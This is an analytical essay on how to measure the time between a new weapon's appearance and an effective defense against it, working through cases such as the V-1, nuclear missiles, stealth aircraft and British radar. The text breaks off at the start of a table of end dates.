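# Measuring and comparing vulnerability windows in military history

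## What a vulnerability window is and what must be fixed before measuring one

A vulnerability window is the period in which a new means of attack has no effective defense. It opens when someone acquires the weapon and closes when the people under attack acquire something that works against it. Its length is called the lag. Soldiers and strategists have argued about such periods since at least the 1930s, mostly without numbers. The measured lag depends heavily on decisions that a researcher has to make before looking up any dates.

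The V-1 flying bomb, a small pilotless aircraft carrying a little under a ton of explosive, is a convenient first case because its window was short. Germany began launching V-1s at London in mid-June 1944. Allied aircraft bombed the factories and launching sites, while fighters, anti-aircraft guns and barrage balloons (tethered balloons whose cables wreck low-flying aircraft) defended against the bombs that still came. Each of these was a counter, meaning any device, tactic or organization that reduces a weapon's effect, however slightly. Over about eighty days the defenders got better at combining them. Toward the end they were bringing down some 75 percent of the bombs, many of the rest missed, and only 9 percent reached London.

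An effective defense is a counter that meets a test of effectiveness stated in advance. If the test is that the defenders bring down three bombs in four, the start date is mid-June, the end date is about the end of August, and the lag is eleven weeks. If the test is that no bomb may reach the city, the defenders never closed the window, because some 2,300 bombs hit London in those eighty days and the main attack stopped only when Allied armies overran the launching sites in France. The balloons alone were a partial counter under either test, because they reduced the harm but did not meet the standard. The 9 percent is the residual vulnerability, the share of attacks that still succeed at a given time.

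### Why people want the number

Many people believe that a rule governs these lags. In October 1945, two months after Hiroshima, Fleet Admiral Chester Nimitz said that no weapon had yet appeared that people could not counter or defend against. On 23 October, President Harry Truman wrote to Congress, "Every new weapon will eventually bring some counter-defense against it" (Truman Library 1945). Venable and Abercrombie (2019) made a similar argument in *Muting the Hype over Hypersonics*, which tried to calm American fears of hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can steer on the way. They quoted the airman Claire Chennault, who before the invention of radar had appealed to an "ancient principle" that every weapon meets an effective counter. Radar then helped to prove him right about the bomber. They wrote that "no one method or technology can exist for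 long without a countermeasure", and expected defenses against hypersonic weapons "soon".

These statements differ in how much they claim. Truman promised that some counter would eventually appear. No case could refute that, because even a balloon cable counts as some counter and "eventually" has no deadline. Chennault promised an effective counter but gave no date. Venable and Abercrombie added a time limit, which gives policy something to rest on, and used it to suggest that the United States might shift money from its own hypersonic weapons to defenses. A government that faces a new weapon can fund the counter and wait if lags are short and regular. If lags run to decades, or vary too much for an average to be useful, it has to consider dispersal, deterrence or treaties in the meantime.

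Older weapons support the rule less than its users suppose. By 1945, soldiers had been firing bullets for five centuries, and nobody had found an adequate answer to them. That year's new glass-fiber body armor promised only marginal help. Armies called many other weapons "answered" when they had only reduced their effect.

Events since 2019 have also cast doubt on "soon." The US Missile Defense Agency is developing the Glide Phase Interceptor, a ship-launched missile meant to hit a hypersonic weapon during its long unpowered glide. Trimble's *MDA Plans Four-Year Acceleration For Hypersonic Interceptor* reports that in April 2026 the agency's director told lawmakers that extra money would bring the interceptor forward from 2035 to 2031. The program's total cost has risen from $832.8 million to $1.31 billion, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Extra $475 Million Puts Hypersonic Interceptor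 Program Back on Track*. The agency also plans a demonstration in 2027 that could lead to an earlier, interim weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *Missile Defense Agency looks to demo hypersonic weapon interceptor in 2027* (2026). Even if the new schedule holds, the purpose-built American defense will arrive twelve years after the article. Whether that counts as "soon" is hard to say, because the article never gives a number of years.

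### Matching and defending

Matching a weapon means acquiring the same weapon as the opponent. Writers on arms races often treat matching as equivalent to defending against the weapon, which completely changes the result for the atomic bomb. On 15 November 1945, Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada declared that "there can be no adequate military defense" against the new weapons and that no single nation could have a monopoly on their use (Truman Library, 1945).

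The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, ending the American monopoly. No state has since acquired a defense that would protect its cities from a large nuclear attack. A researcher who takes the Soviet test as the end date therefore gets a lag of four years, while one who requires an effective defense gets a window that has been open for eighty-one years. By the second definition the bomb is an open case, meaning that only a minimum length is known.

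Atomic bombs are much harder to defend against than conventional ones because even one getting through can be disastrous. On the defenders' best day against the V-1, 28 August 1944, 101 of the flying bombs approached England and four reached London. That was a great success against ordinary explosive, but with atomic warheads it would have meant the destruction of the city, so the defenders would have needed to stop every bomb. If they stopped each one with probability 97/101, independently of the others, the chance of stopping all 101 would be (97/101)<sup>101</sup>, a little under 2 percent. For even odds of stopping them all, that probability would have to be about 99.3 percent. These figures are rough because real interceptions are not independent, but a test of effectiveness clearly has to be much stricter when each attack does more harm.

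There is still a serious argument for caring about the matching date, because a state that can retaliate may never be attacked, and matching then gives it a safety that no interceptor could. Venable and Abercrombie think that once China and Russia also have hypersonic weapons, each side will fear the other less and relations will steady, in something like a conventional version of mutually assured destruction. They may be right, but deterrence works on the opponent's decision to attack and cannot stop a weapon that has been fired. It also fails against an attacker who is willing to accept retaliation or whom the victim cannot identify. It is sensible to record both dates in separate columns, since the matching date shows how long one side could use the weapon without fearing the same in return, and the end date of the window shows how long the victims had no protection.

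### The offense-defense balance

In political science, the offense-defense balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. Defining an open window as a period in which this balance favors the attacker would leave the term ambiguous, because scholars mean different things by "ease". In 1984 the political scientist Jack Levy, who also surveyed historians' judgments of which side had the advantage in which era, listed the definitions in use. They included the ease of conquering territory, the ability to protect a population, the ratio of attacking to defending forces that an attack needs, and the incentive to strike first.

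Later scholars defined the term more precisely but did not agree on one meaning. Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, counts only taking and holding territory as offense. He measures the offense-defense balance either by the probability that a determined aggressor could conquer a state with comparable resources, or by the resource advantage the aggressor would need for a given chance of success. His balance includes geography, social structure and alliances as well as weapons. He thinks conquest is almost never easier than defense, so he uses "offense dominant" to mean only that conquest is easier than usual.

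Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, prefer to measure the balance as what the attacker must spend on forces to take territory, divided by what the defender has spent on its deployed forces. If the defender's army cost $10 billion and an attacker would need one costing $30 billion to beat it, the ratio is 3. If a new weapon cuts the attacker's cost to $15 billion, the ratio falls to 1.5. The balance has moved a long way toward offense, but the attacker must still outspend the defender, and the defender still has an effective defense. The balance can therefore shift without opening a vulnerability window.

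Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio is also easy to confuse with the cost-exchange ratio that missile defense analysts use, which divides what the defender spends to stop one attack by what that attack cost. The cost-exchange ratio concerns single shots, and a higher value is worse for the defender, whereas a higher value of Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio is better for the defender.

Whether the atomic bomb favored offense or defense depends on how the advantage is defined. If the test is whether a state can protect its population, offense has had the advantage since 1945. If the test is ease of conquest, the bomb arguably favored the defender once both sides had it, because an invader of a nuclear-armed state risks losing its own cities. If the test is the incentive to strike first, the answer depends on whether the victim's own bombs would survive the first strike. So a historian's remark that "the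 offense was dominant" in some decade cannot be used to date the start or end of a window until we know which definition the historian meant.

Van Evera uses "windows of vulnerability" in a different sense, to mean shifts in relative power that tempt a declining state to fight before its position gets worse. These windows are larger when conquest is easy. He points out that a reversal in the force ratio between two states from 2:1 to 1:2 matters little if an attacker needs a 3:1 advantage to win, but leaves the declining state open to conquest if 1.5:1 is enough. Such a window can open without a new weapon, through population growth or rearmament, and can close through war, so its dates do not belong in a table of lags.

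### Which weapon

A researcher has to specify which weapon a case is about before looking for dates, and the ballistic missile shows why. A ballistic missile is a rocket that burns its fuel in the first minutes of flight and then coasts to its target. Germany was the first to fire them in war, in September 1944, using V-2s that had a range of about 220 miles and each carried a ton of explosive. The American strategist Brodie (1946), in *Implications for Military Policy*, recalled that long-range rockets had "baffled the defense", while fighters and guns could be extremely effective against bombers. He added that the rockets were inaccurate and very expensive for a weapon that can be used only once. In 1958 the United States activated its first unit for intercontinental ballistic missiles, which carry nuclear warheads over thousands of miles.

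One can treat all of this as one weapon or two. The table uses 1944 and 1958 as provisional start dates. For the end date it uses 1991, when American Patriot batteries first engaged Iraqi missiles in combat, or 2023, when Patriots were engaging Russian missiles over Ukraine. Analysts still dispute how well the Patriot performed in 1991, so a strict researcher might prefer 2023.

| How the researcher draws the case | Start date | End date | Lag as of 2026 |
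|---|---|---|---|
| All ballistic missiles; a defense against any type closes the window | 1944 | 1991 or 2023 | 47 or 79 years |
| All ballistic missiles; only a defense against every type closes it | 1944 | none | open, at least 82 years |
| Short-range missiles with conventional warheads | 1944 | 1991 or 2023 | 47 or 79 years |
| Intercontinental missiles with nuclear warheads | 1958 | none | open, at least 68 years |

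The first way of lumping gives a finished lag but hides that a city still has no defense against a large intercontinental attack, while the second gives an open case but hides that armies now shoot down short-range missiles. Splitting keeps both facts. A workable rule is to split a weapon whenever a defense that is good enough against one version would not be good enough against another. Range matters because a longer-range missile arrives faster. The warhead matters even on the same missile, as the V-1 arithmetic showed.

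Splitting also causes problems. Dividing missiles by range, warhead and launcher can easily produce a dozen rows that all share one history, and if each row counts as an independent observation, missiles will dominate the average. Worse, a researcher who splits after seeing the outcomes can reach almost any answer. This could happen with hypersonic weapons. The Ukrainian outlet razomua.media notes that a Patriot shot down at least one Russian Kinzhal missile over Kyiv in May 2023. The Kinzhal is fast enough to count as hypersonic, so someone who believes in short lags could declare the hypersonic window closed four years after Venable and Abercrombie wrote. But the Kinzhal follows a fairly predictable path, much like an ordinary ballistic missile, while the Glide Phase Interceptor is meant for weapons that maneuver as they glide, and the window for those weapons is open. The same interception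 could even be counted twice, as evidence about both ballistic and hypersonic missiles. To guard against these errors, the researcher should write down what counts as the weapon before checking whether anyone has stopped it. A single interception is weak evidence in any case, since it shows that a defense can work but not how often.

### Which defender and which target

The end date of a vulnerability window depends on which state is defending itself. By 1940 Britain had radar, fighters and a system for directing them, and a researcher could reasonably end the bomber's window in that year. But the British system did not protect Ethiopia, which Italy had bombed in 1935 and 1936 and which had almost no aircraft and few anti-aircraft guns. A lag measured to the first successful defense anywhere shows how long the leading states took to solve the problem. The lag for a weaker state is nearly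 always longer, sometimes by decades, and may not end until a richer ally supplies the equipment.

The size of the attacker's arsenal matters as much. Since 2004, the United States has kept interceptors in Alaska and California to defend against a small intercontinental missile attack, such as one North Korea might launch. Analysts dispute how well they would work even against that, and Russia has far more warheads than the United States has interceptors of this type. One could argue that the American window is closing against North Korea, but not against Russia. The entry for the defender should therefore list both states, or at least record whether they are peers.

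The third thing to settle is the target, usually territory, cities or military forces, because the same weapon can produce a different window for each. An intercontinental missile cannot take and hold ground, so a case about territory has no window to measure. Cities have been exposed since 1958 with no end date. From November 1960 the United States kept missile-carrying submarines at sea, where Soviet missiles could not find them, so a researcher who asked only whether some retaliatory forces would survive could code a lag of about two years. For the missiles that stayed on land in concrete silos, the window is disputed. Around 1980 Ronald Reagan and other critics of arms control warned of a "window of vulnerability" in which accurate Soviet warheads could destroy those silos in a first strike, which is how the phrase entered American politics.

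Hypersonic weapons raise the same question on a smaller scale. Venable and Abercrombie observe that these missiles can barely turn in their last seconds, so they have trouble hitting small, fast-moving targets and work best against large, slow or stationary ones, such as aircraft carriers. A moving truck may never have had much of a vulnerability window to them.

### The order of work

Once a researcher has chosen the weapon, the defender and the target, the rest of the measurement is mostly coding rules, which are written instructions for assigning a date or category to each case. Writing these rules before measuring the lags matters because a researcher who already knows the lags will be tempted to fit the rules to them.

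1. Write down the weapon, the defender and the target, and split the weapon wherever its versions would need different defenses.
2. Write the rule for the start date and apply it to every case. The V-1 clock above started with the first launches at London. Had it started with the first test flights, the lag would have been well over a year.
3. State the test of effectiveness: what share of attacks the defender must stop, over how long, and against an attack of what size.
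4. Decide how to record partial counters, and how to record defenses that pass the test at a price the defender cannot keep paying. Put the date of matching in its own column.
5. Draw up the list of weapons by a rule that takes no account of how famous they are or whether a defense ever arrived.
6. Have at least two people date every case separately from the same written rules, and compare their dates.
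7. Subtract start dates from end dates, keep the open cases in the table with their minimum lengths, and only then average the lags or compare them.

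## Choosing the year of the breakthrough

A new weapon rarely arrives on a single day. Someone has the idea, someone builds an example that works, an armed force acquires enough of them to attack with, and sooner or later the people on the other side find out. These events may fall within a month of one another or decades apart, and a researcher could defend any of them as the start date. The candidates, in rough order, are these:

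| Start date | What has happened by then | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Someone has described the principle or shown it in a laboratory | How long does it take to get from a new idea to a defense against its use? |
| Working prototype | One example does what the weapon is supposed to do | Once a weapon is clearly feasible, how long until a defense exists? |
| Fielding | An armed force has enough weapons and trained crews to attack | For how long could the attacker have struck without facing an effective defense? |
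| First combat use | Someone has attacked with it | For how long did victims face attacks they could not stop? |
| First use at scale | Attackers have used enough of them to affect a campaign | For how long did the weapon shape wars? |
| Recognition by the defender | The people who would have to build a defense know about the weapon and believe in it | How fast do defenders respond once they know? |

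Whether the window starts with the prototype, fielding or first use matters a great deal for weapons that a state develops slowly and in secret, but hardly at all for the atomic bomb, because the United States tested its first device in July 1945 and bombed Hiroshima three weeks later. The order of events also varies, since defenders sometimes learn of a weapon before anyone uses it.

The year of invention is usually the worst choice. The Historical Evaluation and Research Organization's *Historical Trends Related to Weapon Lethality* (1964), a study that the retired American colonel Trevor Dupuy directed for the US Army, covers 18 great advances in killing power, from the long Macedonian pike to the atomic bomb. In every case the idea came long before a working device. A tiny model aircraft flew in 1795, the Wright brothers flew in 1903, and the fighter-bomber appeared in 1917. Measuring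 the vulnerability window for air attack from 1795 would add more than a century in which no airplane could bomb anyone. The study's first annex, *Basic Historical Studies*, points out that nobody recorded the invention of the sword, the bow or the spear, so the oldest weapons have no invention date to use.

A prototype date has a similar weakness. The British officer Patrick Ferguson invented a serviceable breech-loading rifle in 1776, but armies kept muzzle-loaders as their main weapon until the Austro-Prussian War of 1866. A lag counted from 1776 would mostly measure how long armies took to adopt breech-loaders rather than how long soldiers took to protect themselves from them.

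### Brow's three cases

*The Temporal Limits of Technological Advantage* (Brow, 2017) asks how long a state's military lead lasts. Brow, an intelligence officer, wrote it as a thesis at the US Air Force's School of Advanced Air and Space Studies. The Pentagon had recently begun its "third offset strategy" to keep a technological lead over its rivals, and early estimates put the cost at $18 billion or more over five years. Brow wanted to know how long an advantage that money might buy.

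He compared three twentieth-century cases: early-warning radar in Britain and Germany, the American atomic bomb, and American stealth aircraft, whose shape and materials make them hard for radar to detect. In each case he looked at four factors: the political context, the state's scientific and industrial resources, its secrecy, and how well it fitted the technology into its organization and strategy, which he called systemic integration. He measured resources with the Composite Index of National Capability, which combines a state's shares of the world's soldiers, military spending, iron and steel production, energy consumption, population and city-dwellers.

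Brow credits Britain with a radar advantage of about nine months in 1940. Germany had technically better radars and almost twice Britain's score on the index (0.171 against 0.094), but the British had connected their stations to a central command that could send fighters where they were needed. The figure is loose, because he equates the nine months with the Battle of Britain, which historians usually date from July to October. He ends the American atomic advantage with the Soviet test of 1949, four years after Hiroshima. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, had expected the monopoly to last at least twenty years. Stealth gave the United States an advantage of nearly twenty years.

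From these cases Brow concluded that integration and an unstable political environment matter most to how long an advantage lasts. He treated industrial resources as a precondition and thought that secrecy adds only a little time. His overall answer was the "wholly unsatisfying" one that "it depends", mainly on whether the opponent can match the technology. Three cases could hardly support a firmer conclusion, since all four factors differed between them.

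His durations also measure different things. Only the stealth case runs from a new means of attack to a counter. The four years for the bomb end when a rival acquired the same weapon. Radar is itself a counter, so its nine months measure how long Britain was ahead in using a defense.

### The stealth case with a fixed end date

Brow puts the end of the universal American stealth advantage in 2002. Keeping that date and changing only the start gives the following results:

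| Start date | Event | Date | Lag to 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working prototype | Lockheed wins the contract to build one | April 1976 | 26 years |
| The attacker's own judgment | American officials are confident that they lead the Soviet Union | 1984 | about 18 years |
| Recognition | The United States shows its stealth fighter, the F-117, to the public | November 1988 | 14 years |
| First combat use | Invasion of Panama | December 1989 | 13 years |
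| First use at scale | Gulf War | 1991 | 11 years |

The longest lag is more than twice the shortest. A researcher who dated the breakthrough by its invention could go further back, to 1974, when Lockheed's engineers began to develop the F-117's flat, angled surfaces, and get a lag of 28 years. Starting with the German designers who put carbon into an aircraft's skin during the Second World War to absorb radar waves would give a lag of nearly sixty years.

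Several of these dates are disputable. The contract came before there was a prototype, and counting instead from the first test flight, in December 1977, shortens the longest lag by a year. Brow's chronology has no fielding date because he thought the United States had no operational stealth aircraft in the mid-1980s, but the air force had secretly declared its first F-117 unit ready in October 1983. Counting from October 1983 gives 19 years, and that is the best available date for when the United States could first have attacked with the weapon.

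For a weapon designed to evade defenses, the first use against an opponent that has them is a better date than the first use anywhere. The F-117 was first used in combat in Panama in 1989. Panama had no real air defenses, so this showed that the aircraft could drop bombs but not that it could get past defenses. Iraq did have air defenses, and in the 1991 Gulf War the F-117 flew only 2 percent of the attack sorties but struck nearly 40 percent of the strategic targets.

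Recognition is just as hard to date. The American defense secretary announced in August 1980 that the country was developing aircraft that radar could not easily detect, so one could date recognition to 1980, which gives a lag of 22 years. A military may also learn of a weapon before it believes the weapon exists. In 1939 a sympathetic German scientist sent the British a letter that described German radar, among other projects, and the service ministries dismissed it as disinformation. According to Brow, British scientists got a proper hearing only in 1941, after they had intercepted the radars' signals. A coding rule has to specify whether recognition begins when a report arrives or when it is believed.

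The end date is less well supported than any of the start dates, and Brow himself finds it hard to fix. He considers March 1999, when a Serbian missile crew shot down an F-117, but rejects it because the aircraft had been flying the same routes for days and a single loss did not end the advantage. He settles on 2002 because the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, an American think tank, published its first papers that year on "anti-access" strategies, which use layers of defenses to keep American forces at a distance. Publication does not show that such defenses worked by 2002, and no test of effectiveness supports the date. Moving the end to 1999 would shorten every lag in the table by three years but leave the differences between them unchanged.

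Stealth was also never tested against the Soviet air defenses that American engineers designed it to get past. The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991 without the two sides having fought, and Brow calls the advantage over the Soviets "merely speculative". His 18 years therefore begin with a judgment about one defender, the Soviet Union, and end with the defenses of two others, China and post-Soviet Russia. If the defender is the Soviet Union, the only accurate entry is an open case of at least eight years, from fielding in 1983 to 1991, with a note that nobody knows whether Soviet defenses would have failed.

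### Changing the rule between cases

Brow also used different kinds of start date. He counted radar from its use in battle and the atomic bomb from Hiroshima, but stealth from the 1984 judgment that the United States was ahead, five years before anyone used it in combat. The next table keeps his end dates and applies the same start rule to all three cases. The dates for official development are 1935 for British radar, 1942 for the American bomb project and 1976 for Lockheed's stealth contract.

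| Case | Brow's own start date | First combat use | Start of official development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early-warning radar | about 9 months | about 9 months | about 5 years |
| Atomic bomb | 4 years | 4 years | 7 years |
| Stealth | about 18 years | 13 years | 26 years |

Stealth has the longest window and radar the shortest whichever dates are used, so Brow's ranking holds, but the relative lengths change. Stealth lasted four and a half times as long as the atomic monopoly by his own dates, but a little over three times as long if both are counted from first combat use. An analyst estimating how long an advantage another investment like stealth might bring would get a very different answer from each column.

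The start rule also affects his explanations. Brow thinks that advantages do not last long in a world of two superpowers, and he explains the long run of stealth partly by the absence of an equal rival after the Soviet collapse. A 1991 start would fit this explanation well, because almost the whole period would fall after the collapse. But he starts in 1984, which puts seven of the 18 years in the Cold War, when by his own theory the advantage should have been short. He also counts the four years before the United States showed the stealth aircraft to the public, but starts the atomic advantage on the day the secret came out, so secrecy before a weapon became public can lengthen only the stealth advantage.

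Norsk Luftvern's *The Offence Sets the Agenda*, published on a Norwegian air-defense weblog in the summer of 2026 and labeled there as AI-assisted, makes the same error more crudely. It serves here only as an example of the error, not as a source on the history. The article argues that defenses arrive five to ten years after a threat appears in combat. For the nuclear-armed bomber, it dates the mature threat to around 1949 and measures the lag from then to the American Nike Ajax missile in 1953 and the Soviet SA-2 in 1957. The year 1949 makes sense for an American defender, since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb then. But the SA-2 protected the Soviet Union from American bombers, which had carried atomic bombs since 1945, so its lag should be 12 years.

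For short-range ballistic missiles, the article counts from 1991, when Iraq's Scuds exposed the lack of a Western defense, and gets about ten years to the purpose-built PAC-3 interceptor. The Scud had already been in service for three decades, so counting from its fielding would give about forty years. For Shahed drones, the cheap one-way attack drones that Russia has used against Ukraine, the article counts from their use at scale in 2022 to a set of product announcements in July 2026. It starts from a threat's maturity in one case, its public exposure in another and its use at scale in a third, which makes a steady lag of five to ten years easy to find.

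### How long armies take to learn a weapon

Dupuy's work suggests another start date, when an army has learned to use the weapon well. The Historical Evaluation and Research Organization distinguished between the invention of a workable prototype, its adoption by armed forces, and its assimilation, when tactics, organization and doctrine make full use of the weapon. The signs of assimilation included confident use alongside other weapons, flexible use in attack, an ability to cope with countermeasures, and a sharp fall in the user's own casualties.

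The 1964 study put the usual delay between invention and adoption at 15 to 20 years. It attributed this to leftover stocks, tight budgets after a war, and senior officers' attachment to the weapons of their youth. It also noted that armies have few chances to test anything. A French officer commissioned in 1872 at age 21 would have been 63 before he faced a European enemy in 1914.

Assimilation took longer still. The machine gun, the high-explosive shell and quick-firing artillery appeared between 1883 and the mid-1890s, but the study dates their full assimilation to 1918, when the Germans introduced small combat teams that combined fire and movement. The tank and the fighter-bomber appeared in 1916 and 1917 and were fully assimilated in the German campaigns of 1939 and 1940.

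In *The Evolution of Weapons and Warfare* (1980), as quoted by The Dupuy Institute, Dupuy put the interval between a weapon's introduction and its assimilation at "approximately twenty years" in modern times. He thought it had stayed fairly constant even as invention sped up. This interval is easy to confuse with the 15 to 20 years in the 1964 study, which end at adoption. If "introduction" means adoption, the two intervals are consecutive, and the whole path from prototype to full use takes 35 to 40 years. The machine gun roughly fits, with 35 years from 1883 to 1918.

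These figures are rough judgments. Dupuy's team admitted that it is fairly easy to name a time when an army has not yet assimilated a weapon and a time when it has, but harder to date the change. They worked to a tight deadline and left out most of the Russian experience. The figures also describe how slowly the attacker learns, not when the defender finds a countermeasure.

Dupuy thought assimilation "much more significant than invention of a weapon", according to The Dupuy Institute's *Trevor Dupuy and Technological Determinism in Digital Age Warfare* (2018). A researcher who agrees could start the tank's window in 1939 instead of 1916, on the grounds that the earlier tank was a much weaker threat. Starting at assimilation doesn't work for the atomic bomb. Cities had been vulnerable to it since 1945, but the 1964 study found that armies had only just begun to assimilate nuclear weapons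 by 1953. Dupuy treated strategic nuclear weapons as the one exception to his view that new weapons change little until armies have built new tactics around them.

Defenders may also learn faster than attackers. The historian Theodore Ropp, who wrote part of the third annex to the Historical Evaluation and Research Organization's study, found it "quite astonishing" how flexibly small units countered the machine gun, the magazine rifle and quick-firing artillery, compared with how slowly armies developed the same weapons for attack. He offered this more as a possibility than as a firm result. If he was right, soldiers may have had some counters to a weapon before its owners had fully learned to attack with it, so a lag measured from assimilation can be zero or negative.

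### Defenses that came first

The lag between threat and defense for British radar can be negative, near zero or 23 years, depending on the dates chosen. Britain began developing its Chain Home network of early-warning stations in 1935, and the stations began a continuous watch in April 1939. The main German raids came in the summer of 1940. If the lag is measured from those raids to the start of the continuous watch, it is negative by a little over a year. If it ends only when the defense has proved itself against an attack, it is zero or a few months. If it is measured from the German airplane raids on London in 1917, whose memory helped to drive the British program, to 1940, it is 23 years.

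Norsk Luftvern avoids the negative number by calling Chain Home a response to a threat that had been "visible for a decade". That start date is defensible only if the window for every other weapon also starts when its threat became visible, and the article does not do this.

A researcher can handle cases where the defense came before the weapon by recording both exposure and lead. Exposure equals the lag when the lag is positive and zero otherwise, and lead is the time by which the defense came first. Suppose one weapon had a lag of nine years and defenders were ready for a second weapon three years early. Averaging the lags of 9 and −3 gives 3 years, averaging the exposures of 9 and 0 gives 4.5, and dropping the second weapon gives 9. The 4.5 is the average time that people went unprotected. The 9 measures only how long a window lasts once it has opened, so an author who reports it should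 say that it excludes weapons for which a defense was ready in advance.

A defense prepared in advance should count as effective from the day it was ready only if it met the stated test when the attack came. For example, prewar US Army doctrine led to three types of tank destroyer, vehicles designed to stop enemy armor, but the Dupuy Institute notes that they performed relatively poorly against German tanks in Europe. Measuring the lag to the date the army adopted them would give zero or a negative number despite that performance. If no attack ever came, the researcher should mark the entry "untested", as with Soviet defenses against stealth.

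### Which date to use

The main start date for a vulnerability window should be fielding, the day the attacker first had enough working weapons and trained crews to attack the named defender. The defender was exposed from that day, even if it did not know about the weapon or the attacker chose not to use it. The V-1's fielding date is close to its date of first use, because Germany began firing almost as soon as it could. Stealth aircraft were fielded in 1983.

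First combat use is also a good candidate for the breakthrough year. It is usually public, and two researchers are more likely to agree on the day of an attack than on how many aircraft are "enough". It also avoids counting years in which nobody was harmed. But attackers decide when to use a weapon for political reasons that have little to do with the defender's progress, and a state can coerce its neighbors with a weapon it never fires. First combat use therefore works better as the standard alternative to the fielding date. It must also replace the fielding date when records are missing or secret. The resulting lag is a minimum, because the attacker must have had the weapon before using it.

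Whichever date the main lag starts from, the researcher should record all six dates for each weapon, leave a blank where evidence is missing, and report the main lag together with the lag from first combat use and the full range. For stealth, with Brow's doubtful 2002 as the end date, the lag would be 19 years from fielding, 13 from first combat use, and between 11 and 28 depending on the start date. Researchers comparing weapons should then repeat the comparison with first combat use as the start date for every weapon. If the order of the weapons changes, they should report that next to the main result.

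## Deciding when a defense counts as effective

The end date of a vulnerability window depends on the test of effectiveness, even when nobody disputes what happened. A researcher can choose among at least five tests: the first successful interception, general deployment of the defense, a set interception rate, attacker losses too high to sustain, and the attacker's abandonment of the weapon. For the V-1 flying bomb, these tests give windows ranging from three days to more than nine months, counted from the first launch.

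### What each test measures

The first successful interception is usually the easiest event to put a date on, and it matters when people doubted that anyone could stop the weapon. But one interception, like that of the Kinzhal over Kyiv, does not show how often the defense works, so ending the window there can make a long window look short.

Under the general deployment test, a defense counts as effective once the defender has put its planned equipment and crews in place. Military records often include this date, and the attacker's weapon is also dated by its fielding, so the lag starts and ends with the same kind of event. However, armies sometimes deploy defenses that do not work well, as the American tank destroyers showed.

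Counting a defense as effective once it stops a set share of attacks, such as three in four, comes closest to what people under attack want to know. This standard requires counts of how many attacks the enemy made and how many failed, which do not exist in peacetime and are often unreliable in wartime. The threshold is also partly arbitrary, since there is no reason to choose 75 percent over 70.

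Attacker losses matter mainly for the raids still to come. If an air force loses 5 percent of its crews on every sortie (one flight by one aircraft), only 0.95<sup>30</sup>, or about 21 percent, survive 30 sorties, the length of a first tour in the wartime RAF's Bomber Command. Yet 95 of every 100 bombers return from each raid, and most of them have dropped their bombs. Whether 5 percent is too much also depends on replacements. A force of 1,000 bombers that receives 25 new ones between raids shrinks until it levels off near 500, where the new bombers offset the losses, and the attacker may accept that. Judging a defense by attacker losses makes no sense for a missile, which never comes back, or for a nuclear attack that needs no second raid.

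When an attacker abandons a weapon, it can be a sign that the defense works, because attackers know their own weapons and presumably stop using one when they decide it is no longer worth using. But an attacker may also stop because it has run out of fuel, lost its bases or lost the war.

None of these tests takes account of what the defense costs, which needs a judgment of its own.

### How strict the test should be

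Suppose an attacker makes N attacks and the defender stops each one with probability p. On average, N(1 − p) attacks get through. If the outcomes are independent of one another, the probability that none gets through is p<sup>N</sup>. For 100 attacks this gives:

| Probability of stopping each attack | Average number that get through | Chance that none gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | about 0.003% |
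| 0.99 | 1 | 37% |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 90% |

Against 100 independent attacks, a defender who improves from stopping 90 percent to stopping 99 percent can expect a tenth of the damage but still has a nearly two-in-three chance of taking at least one hit.

The interception rate a defense needs depends on how much harm one attack does. If each attack that gets through kills h people, and the defender will accept at most H deaths from N attacks, the defense has to stop at least a fraction p = 1 − H/(Nh) of them. The V-1 killed 6,184 people in Britain, according to Alexander's *The Worsted Manufacturer, Roderick Hill and 'the most courageous decision'*, and about 2,400 of the bombs reached London, so each bomb that got through killed roughly two and a half people. Suppose 100 bombs approach each day and the government will accept 50 deaths a day. Then 20 bombs may get through, so the defense has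 to stop 80 percent. If each bomb carried a nuclear warhead that killed 50,000 people, the same average of 50 deaths a day would allow one warhead through every thousand days, and the defense would have to stop 99.999 percent.

Using one interception rate for every weapon makes the lags easy to compare, but it ignores differences in the harm the weapons do. It seems better to hold the acceptable harm constant and let the required rate vary. Governments do not publish the number of deaths they will accept, so the researcher has to pick one. That number is arbitrary, but it appears only once, where readers can see it and replace it.

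The assumption of independence can also fail badly. Hill (1948), who commanded Britain's air defenses, gives an example in his official despatch, *Air Operations by Air Defence of Great Britain and Fighter Command*. On 24 December 1944, about 50 German aircraft launched V-1s at Manchester from an unexpected direction. Thirty bombs crossed the coast and the defenders shot down none, although they stopped 63 percent over that winter as a whole. If the attacks had been independent, the chance of thirty failures at that rate would have been less than one in a trillion.

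The average number of attacks that get through is N(1 − p) whether or not attacks are independent, but using p<sup>N</sup> as the chance of stopping them all assumes independence. A defense that stops everything on nine days out of ten and nothing on the tenth has an average rate of 90 percent. Its chance of a perfect day is also 90 percent, compared with 0.003 percent in the table, but on the tenth day all 100 attacks get through. A good test therefore sets a limit for the worst day as well as for the average.

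### The V-1 campaign week by week

Germany launched its first ten flying bombs at England in the early hours of 13 June 1944. Five crashed almost at once, four reached southern England, and the defenders shot down none. Sustained firing began on the evening of 15 June. By midnight on the 16th the defenders had observed 155 bombs and brought down 33, while 73 had reached Greater London, according to *The Flying Bomb*, a chapter of the British official history of the country's air defense.

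The table combines weekly figures from that chapter and from Hill with the gunners' results from Alexander, which are in the last column. The first column of percentages includes the results of fighters, guns and balloons. The last column covers only the bombs that the guns fired at, and its weeks are placed by counting from 17 July, when the guns moved to the coast.

| Period in 1944 | Share of observed bombs destroyed | Share of observed bombs reaching London | Share destroyed of those the guns engaged |
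|---|---|---|---|
| 15–16 June | 21% | 47% | about 10% until mid-July |
| Week before 6 July | 41% | 48% | |
| 6–13 July | 57% | 34% | |
| 17–23 July | 50% | 43% | 17% |
| 24–30 July | above 57% | just over 25% | 24% |
| 31 July–6 August | no weekly figure | no weekly figure | 27% |
| 7–13 August | no weekly figure | no weekly figure | 40% |
| Third week of August | 74% | no weekly figure | 55% |
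| Fourth week of August | 62% | no weekly figure | 60% |
| Last days of August | 83% | no weekly figure | 74% |

For the weeks without a figure, the official history says only that the share destroyed was rising steadily. Over the whole period from 13 June to 15 July it was 42 percent. Each test then gives its own end date:

| Test | End date | Lag from 13 June 1944 |
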